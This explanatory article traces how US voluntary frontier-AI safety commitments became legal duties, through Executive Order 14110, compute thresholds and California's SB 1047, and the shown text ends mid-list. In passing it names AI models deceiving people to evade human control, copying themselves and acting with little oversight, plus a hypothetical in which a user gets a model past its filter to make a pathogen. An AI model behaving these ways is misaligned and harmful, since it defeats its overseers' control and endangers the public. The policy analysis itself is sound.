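# How the United States turned voluntary frontier AI safeguards into law, from Executive Order 14110 to SB 53

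## The voluntary practices and the kinds of legal duty that could bind them

Frontier AI regulation in the United States concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It targets catastrophic risk, the chance that such a model helps someone cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, or causes them itself after its developer loses control of it. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

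From 2023, AI companies promised governments that they would test their models, share what they learned about risks and publish safety plans. Senator Scott Wiener's office described his bill, SB 53, as one that "codifies these voluntary commitments" in the press release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some of the companies' promises are now legal duties in those states, while others remain voluntary.

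### What developers had promised by mid-2024

Two sets of commitments matter most. On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments drawn up with the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

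Between them, the two documents contain five practices that later laws took up or tried to take up:

- testing before release, by the company's own staff and by outsiders;
- sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model;
- publishing a safety framework, a written account of how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk;
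- stopping development or deployment if the company cannot contain the risk.

The first three practices come from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first is red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Companies promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, bias, and a model's capacity to control physical systems or copy itself. They also promised to give only staff who need it access to model weights, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. Finally, they agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including their safety evaluations. The remaining commitments, on watermarks, bug bounties, social research and beneficial uses, are mostly not relevant to what follows.

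The safety framework and the promise to stop came from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. According to AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged whether a model had reached them and decided whether its precautions were enough. Governments could give input "as appropriate". Outside checkers had an even weaker role, since companies only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework.

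Both governments and supporters treated these promises as provisional. The July 2023 commitments were to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a bridge to government action. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul promises and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

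### What followed when a firm fell short

The commitments carried no penalty and created no body to monitor them. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS on the day of the first announcement, noted that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. There was an indirect legal route, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that a company that broke a public promise could face such action.

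In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

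These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a firm has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But the low scores mean that outsiders could not tell which firms had kept their commitments. The commitments were also vague, which largely explains why two researchers who scored every item separately disagreed on about a quarter of them.

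In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaching the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a six-page safety document only three weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, but no one had authority to decide who was right. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as deployment, since Google had labelled the first release a preview. OpenAI had avoided a similar argument that year by stating that its GPT-4.1 model was "not a frontier model" and so needed no safety report.

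Some signatories did not publish the safety frameworks they had promised. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that had joined the Seoul commitments had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published none, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI.

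A company could also change the promise. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It kept its existing protections and added regular public risk reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors lagged behind. They came to think the change was defensible, though they describe a resulting loss of trust. The Seoul text allowed companies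 to alter their approach as long as they published their reasons.

### Six kinds of legal duty

A legislature that wants to make such promises binding has to choose what the law will require. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model before release to see whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The legislature can turn that promise into a legal duty in six ways, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

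A reporting duty requires the developer to give information, such as the results of the biological tests, to a government body, usually in confidence. The developer breaks the law if it withholds or falsifies the results, whatever they show. If the duty covers only tests the developer chooses to run, a developer that runs none has nothing to report.

A transparency duty would require a developer to publish its safety framework, including the part on biological weapons, and perhaps a report on each new model with the test results. Researchers, journalists and customers could then compare companies. A developer that ran a weak test would still comply with the law if it described the test honestly.

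An adherence duty requires a developer to do what it promised in its own framework. If it promised to test every model for biological risk before release but skips the test to meet a launch date, the state can seek a penalty even if nobody was harmed. The developer still writes the standard, which gives it a reason to promise less. It may also put its more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic, for example, addresses its legal obligations in a Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

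Under a safeguard duty, the standard comes from outside the company. A statute might require reasonable care and leave a court or regulator to decide whether the biological tests were good enough and whether the developer should have released the model at all. A developer that fully followed a poor plan could still breach the duty. These questions are much harder for a court than whether a document is on a website, and the science does not always answer them. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with human participants could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

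In an independent audit, an outside body checks a company's compliance. The auditor might confirm that the biological tests took place, read the unredacted results and report any gap between the framework and the company's practice. How demanding the audit is depends on the standard applied. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework strengthens an adherence duty, while one who has to judge whether the precautions were adequate makes much the same judgment as a court would under a safeguard duty. In external red-teaming, which the companies had promised in 2023, outside testers examine the model rather than the company.

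Prior approval is the most demanding duty. The developer would submit its biological test results to an authority and wait for permission before release, as a drug maker does before it sells a new medicine. Neither SB 53 nor SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required prior approval.

### The 10^26 threshold

A law must also define which models it covers. The White House commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the current frontier, and companies could argue about what that meant. The state laws instead define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the same figure.

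A standard formula, given in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI development, shows how large a model that is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

Parameters are the model's weights, and for a language model the examples are tokens, fragments of text about the length of a short word. The 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the step in which the model learns from the token takes twice as many again. A model with 1 trillion parameters that goes once through 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

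6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations,

just over the line. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count. If the same model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the total would fall to about 10^25. That is the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, and far below the American threshold.

A second way to calculate the same figure is from the hardware. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second (roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100), has a combined peak of 3 × 10^19. Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the peak. At 40%, the cluster performs 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in about 96 days. It needs about 129 days at 30% and about 77 at 50%.

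A developer can make this calculation from its own records before training begins, but outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. It marks the estimate as speculative, a label it uses for figures that could be up to 31 times too high or too low, so the true figure could be well below the threshold or far above it. A state therefore has to rely largely on the developer's information to determine whether a particular model falls under its law.

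The number of covered models is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26, and projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will eventually cover models well behind the most advanced. The state laws partly account for this by placing their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

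### Orders, rules and statutes

The same duty can last for decades or for months, depending on the instrument that creates it. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Agencies issue rules under authority delegated by the legislature. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, and follow a similar procedure to repeal it, so a new administration needs longer to undo a rule than an executive order. Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's authority.

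A statute needs a vote of the legislature and, ordinarily, the signature of the president or governor, who may veto it. It then remains in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Federal law can also displace a state statute, which is called preemption.

A new president could, on the first day in office, revoke an executive order that requires the developer in the example to report its biological tests. A state statute with the same requirement would remain in force unless Congress or the courts intervened.

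| Date | Measure | Form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Voluntary | Seven companies signed at first, 16 by July 2024 |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary | 16 companies signed at first, 20 by February 2025 |
| September 2024 | SB 1047, California | Bill | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
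| September 2025 | SB 53, California | State statute | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | State statute | The legislature rewrote it in 2026 |
| 2026 | Illinois frontier AI act | State statute | Enacted |
| September 2026 | New commitments by developers | Voluntary | Signed |

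## Reporting to the federal government: Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

The companies' promise to share information with the government was the first to become a legal duty. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines and commissioning studies. But Section 4.2 also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models and from anyone who owned the hardware to train them.

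### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities.

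The companies had to give the government information, on an ongoing basis, about:

- training, including planned training runs and the physical and digital security around them;
- model weights, including who owned and held them and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, with a description of what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies were to report the results of tests based on that guidance. Until it was ready, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. All four resemble subjects on the list that companies had accepted at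 the White House in July 2023. That list also included chemical and radiological weapons and bias, which the interim requirement left out.

Under Section 4.2(a)(ii), any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The owner did not have to be an AI developer, so the clause also covered cloud companies that only rented their machines to others.

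The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of those services would have to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities. The legal basis for these clauses was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers during a declared national emergency. The companies' voluntary commitments had included no similar requirements.

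### Thresholds for models and clusters

Before training a model, a developer cannot be sure what it will be able to do, which makes a definition based on dangerous abilities hard to apply. The order therefore set provisional thresholds for the number of computing operations used in training, which Commerce was to update regularly. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. By the formula given earlier, a biological model with 20 billion parameters passes that lower threshold after training on about 830 billion tokens.

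A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At that peak, the time needed to train a model at the general threshold is

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Real training runs are slower. The cluster needs about 39 days at 30% of its peak, 29 days at 40% and 23 days at 50%. It would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes at its peak, or 42 minutes at 40%.

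A cluster of this size contains about 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, which takes about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations, has less than a third of the computing capacity that would make it reportable. Its owner would have to report a covered model trained on it, but not the cluster itself. From the cluster clause, the government mainly learned who could train a covered model within weeks, including owners who had announced no plan to do so.

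### The Defense Production Act and the first survey

Biden based the reporting requirements for models and clusters on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Act's main powers let the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of critical goods. The order used neither power and relied instead on section 705, which lets the president demand information, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

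President Obama had delegated this power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 in 2012. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, uses it to regularly survey industries that matter to defence. The bureau says a company that receives a survey must answer it fully and on time, even if it has promised a customer or supplier to keep the information secret. The bureau treats the answers as confidential and may release them only if it finds that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defence.

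This choice of statute limited what the order could require. Section 705 lets the bureau gather information, but not order a company to test a model or improve its security, and the confidentiality rule made it harder to require public disclosure. However, the Act did allow Commerce to check companies' answers through inspections and sworn testimony, which were stronger means than it proposed to use.

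The bureau sent its first AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) connects the survey to a White House announcement that month that Commerce had begun to require reports on the most powerful models, including safety test results. Companies that received the survey now had to share such information, but it was a one-time request and did not reach developers the bureau had overlooked.

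### The rule proposed in September 2024

On 11 September 2024, the bureau proposed a rule that would have turned the survey into a regular duty to report without being asked (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, any American company or person planning a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months, or planning to acquire a large enough cluster, would have had to notify the bureau by email.

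A developer that intends to start such a run in September must include it in the notice due on 15 April, which covers everything planned up to 15 October. The government therefore learns of the run about five months before it begins. The bureau then sends questions, and the developer has 30 days to answer. The developer has 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. Once it has no more activities to report, it must confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it can stop filing.

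The questions had to cover the topics listed in the order (training, weights and red-team results) and other information about safety, reliability and national security risks. The bureau could also ask about other topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) considered this flexibility one of the rule's most important features because the questions could change as the technology did.

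The proposal also changed some of the order's thresholds:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
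| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought in others, since a company could no longer stay below the threshold by spreading connected machines over several buildings. The rule would also have counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, as two operations. A developer that counted it as one could have trained a model almost twice as large before reporting it.

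The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also observed that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. The reporting duty would therefore have applied mostly to plans at first.

The bureau's existing survey regulations set the penalties. If a company did not answer, the bureau could issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who wilfully failed to comply faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a company that could afford such a training run, but its executives might care more about the prospect of prosecution.

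### A duty to report tests, but not to run them

The order required companies to share information with the federal government, but their promise to share information about risks with one another remained voluntary. The other four practices that later laws took up also remained voluntary: testing models before release, protecting model weights, publishing a safety framework, and stopping work on a model whose risks the company could not contain.

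Even so, this was a substantial change. Under the White House commitments, as Bullock points out, a company could choose what to share and when. With a survey or a rule, the government chose the questions and the deadline, and it could prosecute a company that refused to answer.

The order required developers to report test results, but it did not require them to run tests. Its interim clause covered the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted", and NIST's guidance was meant to enable developers to test their models. A developer that had never tested whether its model helped novices make biological weapons could truthfully answer that it had no results. Similarly, a company with poor security around its model weights had to describe that security accurately but did not have to improve it.

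The law firm Steptoe also notes, in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, that the proposed rule would let the bureau collect data about safety measures but not require any particular one. Steptoe expected some indirect pressure, however, because companies might review their practices if they knew their answers could influence later policy. A developer that had run no biological tests would have had to say so to an agency that could compare it with its competitors. The duty might also have discouraged some tests, because a company that feared a bad result could avoid having to report one by not testing.

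### Did the order stretch the Act too far?

Critics, including prominent Republican officials, argued that Biden had used an emergency law for something Congress never intended. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told the bureau that the government should not use the Defense Production Act for non-emergency purposes with no direct connection to defence production. President George H.W. Bush had raised a similar objection in 1992, according to Bullock, saying that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would intrude on the lives of Americans who owned and worked in businesses. In 2021 the former federal judge Jamie Baker predicted that using it on AI companies would be controversial, although he thought the authority was strong.

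Others object more broadly to how presidents have used the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the Act a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy and says administrations of both parties have used it under an ever-wider definition of national defence.

But Congress itself widened that definition. Levin (2025), in testimony from the Congressional Research Service, lists this change among those made to the Act and notes that it expanded the purposes for which presidents may use the Act. The statute now covers energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure, among other things. Bullock adds that presidents of both parties have used the Act for decades for purposes not directly related to defence production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy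 crisis. He argues that critics can reasonably call the AI reports bad policy but would struggle to show that they were illegal.

The bureau based its own case on the needs of the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know whether such models were available, whether they were reliable enough for work in which a failure could kill someone, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

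Most of the questions about training, reliability and security fit this reasoning well. Questions about whether a model could copy itself or help a terrorist make a biological weapon are further from the usual subject of an industrial survey, and only the last part of the bureau's argument connects them to such a survey. The critics' best point is that the new reports would continue indefinitely, whereas the bureau had traditionally used section 705 for one-off studies, including one of the AI industry in 1994. However, the section does not rule out continuing reports, and it allows the president to require reports by regulation. Bullock's reply seems stronger than the objection on the wording of the statute, but there was never a final rule for the courts to review.

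The safety information that companies supplied could also help the government as a customer. Inside Government Contracts, a law blog, observed that the survey might show officials which AI capabilities they wanted to buy and which models were secure enough for defence use. OpenAI asked the bureau to use the information only to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI was available, and to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four times, more time to answer, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of its data.

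Neither company opposed mandatory reporting itself. Bullock thought probably only a developer subject to the rule could challenge it in court, so he considered a lawsuit unlikely. He expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

### The revocation and what survived it

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda of the previous administration. The opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Commerce had taken more than ten months to propose a rule under the AI order, and the revocation came 101 days after the comment period on that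 rule ended.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Section 5, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, ordered a review of all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption until it was done.

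Commerce did not adopt the proposed rule. The rule would have become section 702.7 of the bureau's regulations, but on 20 July 2026 that part of eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of its regulations, still ended at section 702.6. The answers to the January 2024 survey remained confidential because the Defense Production Act, not the revoked order, protects them. Commerce does not appear to have said publicly what it did with the answers. Without the quarterly rule, the companies had no duty to keep them up to date.

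The government kept the power to ask for such reports after the order was revoked. Trump left the 2012 delegation to Commerce in place, and *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that he later amended it to change which departments handle energy. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that the administration was still turning to the Act that October to increase fuel production. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau would survey about 500 organisations involved in industrial 3D printing. Trump also continued the emergency behind the cloud-computing clauses, as he told Congress in a March 2025 letter.

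The revocation removed the instruction to use these powers on frontier AI. The administration did not have to repeal a statute, win a court case or show that the reports had been useless or too expensive. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A final rule would have taken longer to remove than the order, but the administration could still have weakened it quickly. The bureau's regulations already let it excuse a company from answering if it finds that compliance would be impractical, and Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to use such exemptions. A federal statute would have been more secure. Three months before the revocation, Bullock wrote that, ideally, Congress would pass one explicitly authorising the reports.

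## A duty to take safeguards: California's SB 1047 and its veto

In February 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that went well beyond the order's reporting duties. It would have required developers to test their largest models, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and hold back any model that remained too dangerous. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

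### The models and harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The cost condition could exclude a model that exceeded the computing threshold. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, they would cost $139 million. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, a model just over the computing threshold would cost less than the required $100 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the computing threshold every year, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold, apart from adjustments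 for inflation.

In June 2024, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. By that estimate, the bill covered no model known to exist at the time.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, could also make someone a developer under the bill. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, took on the full set of duties for the result. The original developer remained responsible for the risks of "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Oddly, the definition included a copy with less fine-tuning only if that fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a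 copy that someone had cheaply retrained to remove its safeguards, although the developer still had to explain how its tests dealt with such changes.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime;
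- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

### What developers had to do

Under the bill, a developer had to protect a covered model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, before training it. The developer also had to write a safety framework, called a "safety and security protocol", publish it with limited redactions, and follow it. The framework had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was complying.

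The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The framework had to describe when the developer would use the shutdown, and the developer had to consider whether shutting down the model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would also have required a developer to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer would have had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model.

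If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to such internal use. The developer would judge the risk, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgment in court. As worded, the ban depended on the size of the risk, so even a very careful developer could have breached it.

| Provision | Kind of duty | Earlier voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|
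| Publish a safety framework | Transparency | Seoul commitments |
| Carry out the framework as written | Adherence | Seoul commitments, though companies could change their approach |
| Test for critical harm before release | Safeguard | White House commitments |
| Protect model weights | Safeguard | White House commitments |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Safeguard | Seoul commitments, but each company set its own limit |
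| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Safeguard | None |
| Be able to shut a model down | Safeguard | None |
| Send compliance statements and incident reports to the state | Reporting | Partly, in the promise to share information about risks |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Independent audit | None |
| Check the customers of large computing clusters | Safeguard, for computing providers | None |

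Wiener presented the bill as codifying commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That description was fair for testing, securing model weights and publishing a framework, but the companies had never promised to let a court decide whether their precautions were good enough.

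### Computing providers and enforcement

The bill also applied to operators of computing clusters large enough to be reportable under Executive Order 14110. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for. It also required the operator to assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. Unlike the cloud clauses in Biden's order, these duties covered American customers too.

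The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation. A developer faced a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For the $139 million model above, those limits are $13.9 million and $41.7 million. The state could also recover compensation and punitive damages, which could have been much larger than the penalty after a catastrophe. Cluster operators faced smaller fines, up to $50,000 for a first violation, whether or not anyone was harmed.

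The bill relied on developers to judge their own models, so the state needed a way to learn about bad judgments. The bill therefore protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that their company was breaking the rules or that a model was dangerous.

### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener made major changes in August, shortly before the final votes. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to companies, academics and open-source developers. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* notes that many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what changed:

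| | July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for precautions | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Bar on release | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" |
| Uses under the bar | Commercial or public | Also most internal uses |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Compliance statements | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
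| Main civil penalty | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Safety framework | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |

The July text required a developer's framework to provide reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide how confident anyone could be that a model was safe enough. The change to reasonable care meant that a court would instead judge the developer's conduct, by asking whether it took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Suppose the best available tests cannot show whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that ran all of them might well have taken reasonable care, but it would struggle to offer reasonable assurance.

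The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. "Reasonable assurance" was likely the stricter standard, but courts had centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

The final text limited the main civil penalty to cases where critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings considered the limit on enforcement the most significant amendment and wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only in those cases, but the final text had removed a similar limit on injunctions. Calvin points out, however, that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a developer from releasing a model without testing it for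 biological risks, but would have had to show that irreparable injury was threatened.

The amendments also strengthened the bill in places. Developers would have to make their safety frameworks public, and the ban on unreasonable risk would also cover developers that kept a dangerous model for their own use.

### How a court might have judged reasonable care

Suppose a developer trains a covered model that does well on quick tests of biological knowledge. The developer's safety framework then requires a laboratory trial with human participants to find out whether the model really helps novices. The trial would take four months. The developer removes the requirement, adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and releases the model. Its two main competitors had run trials before releasing similar models. Six months later, someone gets past the filter with a widely known trick and uses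 the model's instructions to make a pathogen that kills hundreds of people.

The Attorney General would first have to connect the deaths to the model. If an ordinary person could have found the same instructions online, the deaths would not count as critical harm. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines public but obscure virology papers as an expert would. Its output could still count.

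The court would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill listed four considerations, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety framework;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the framework and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models;
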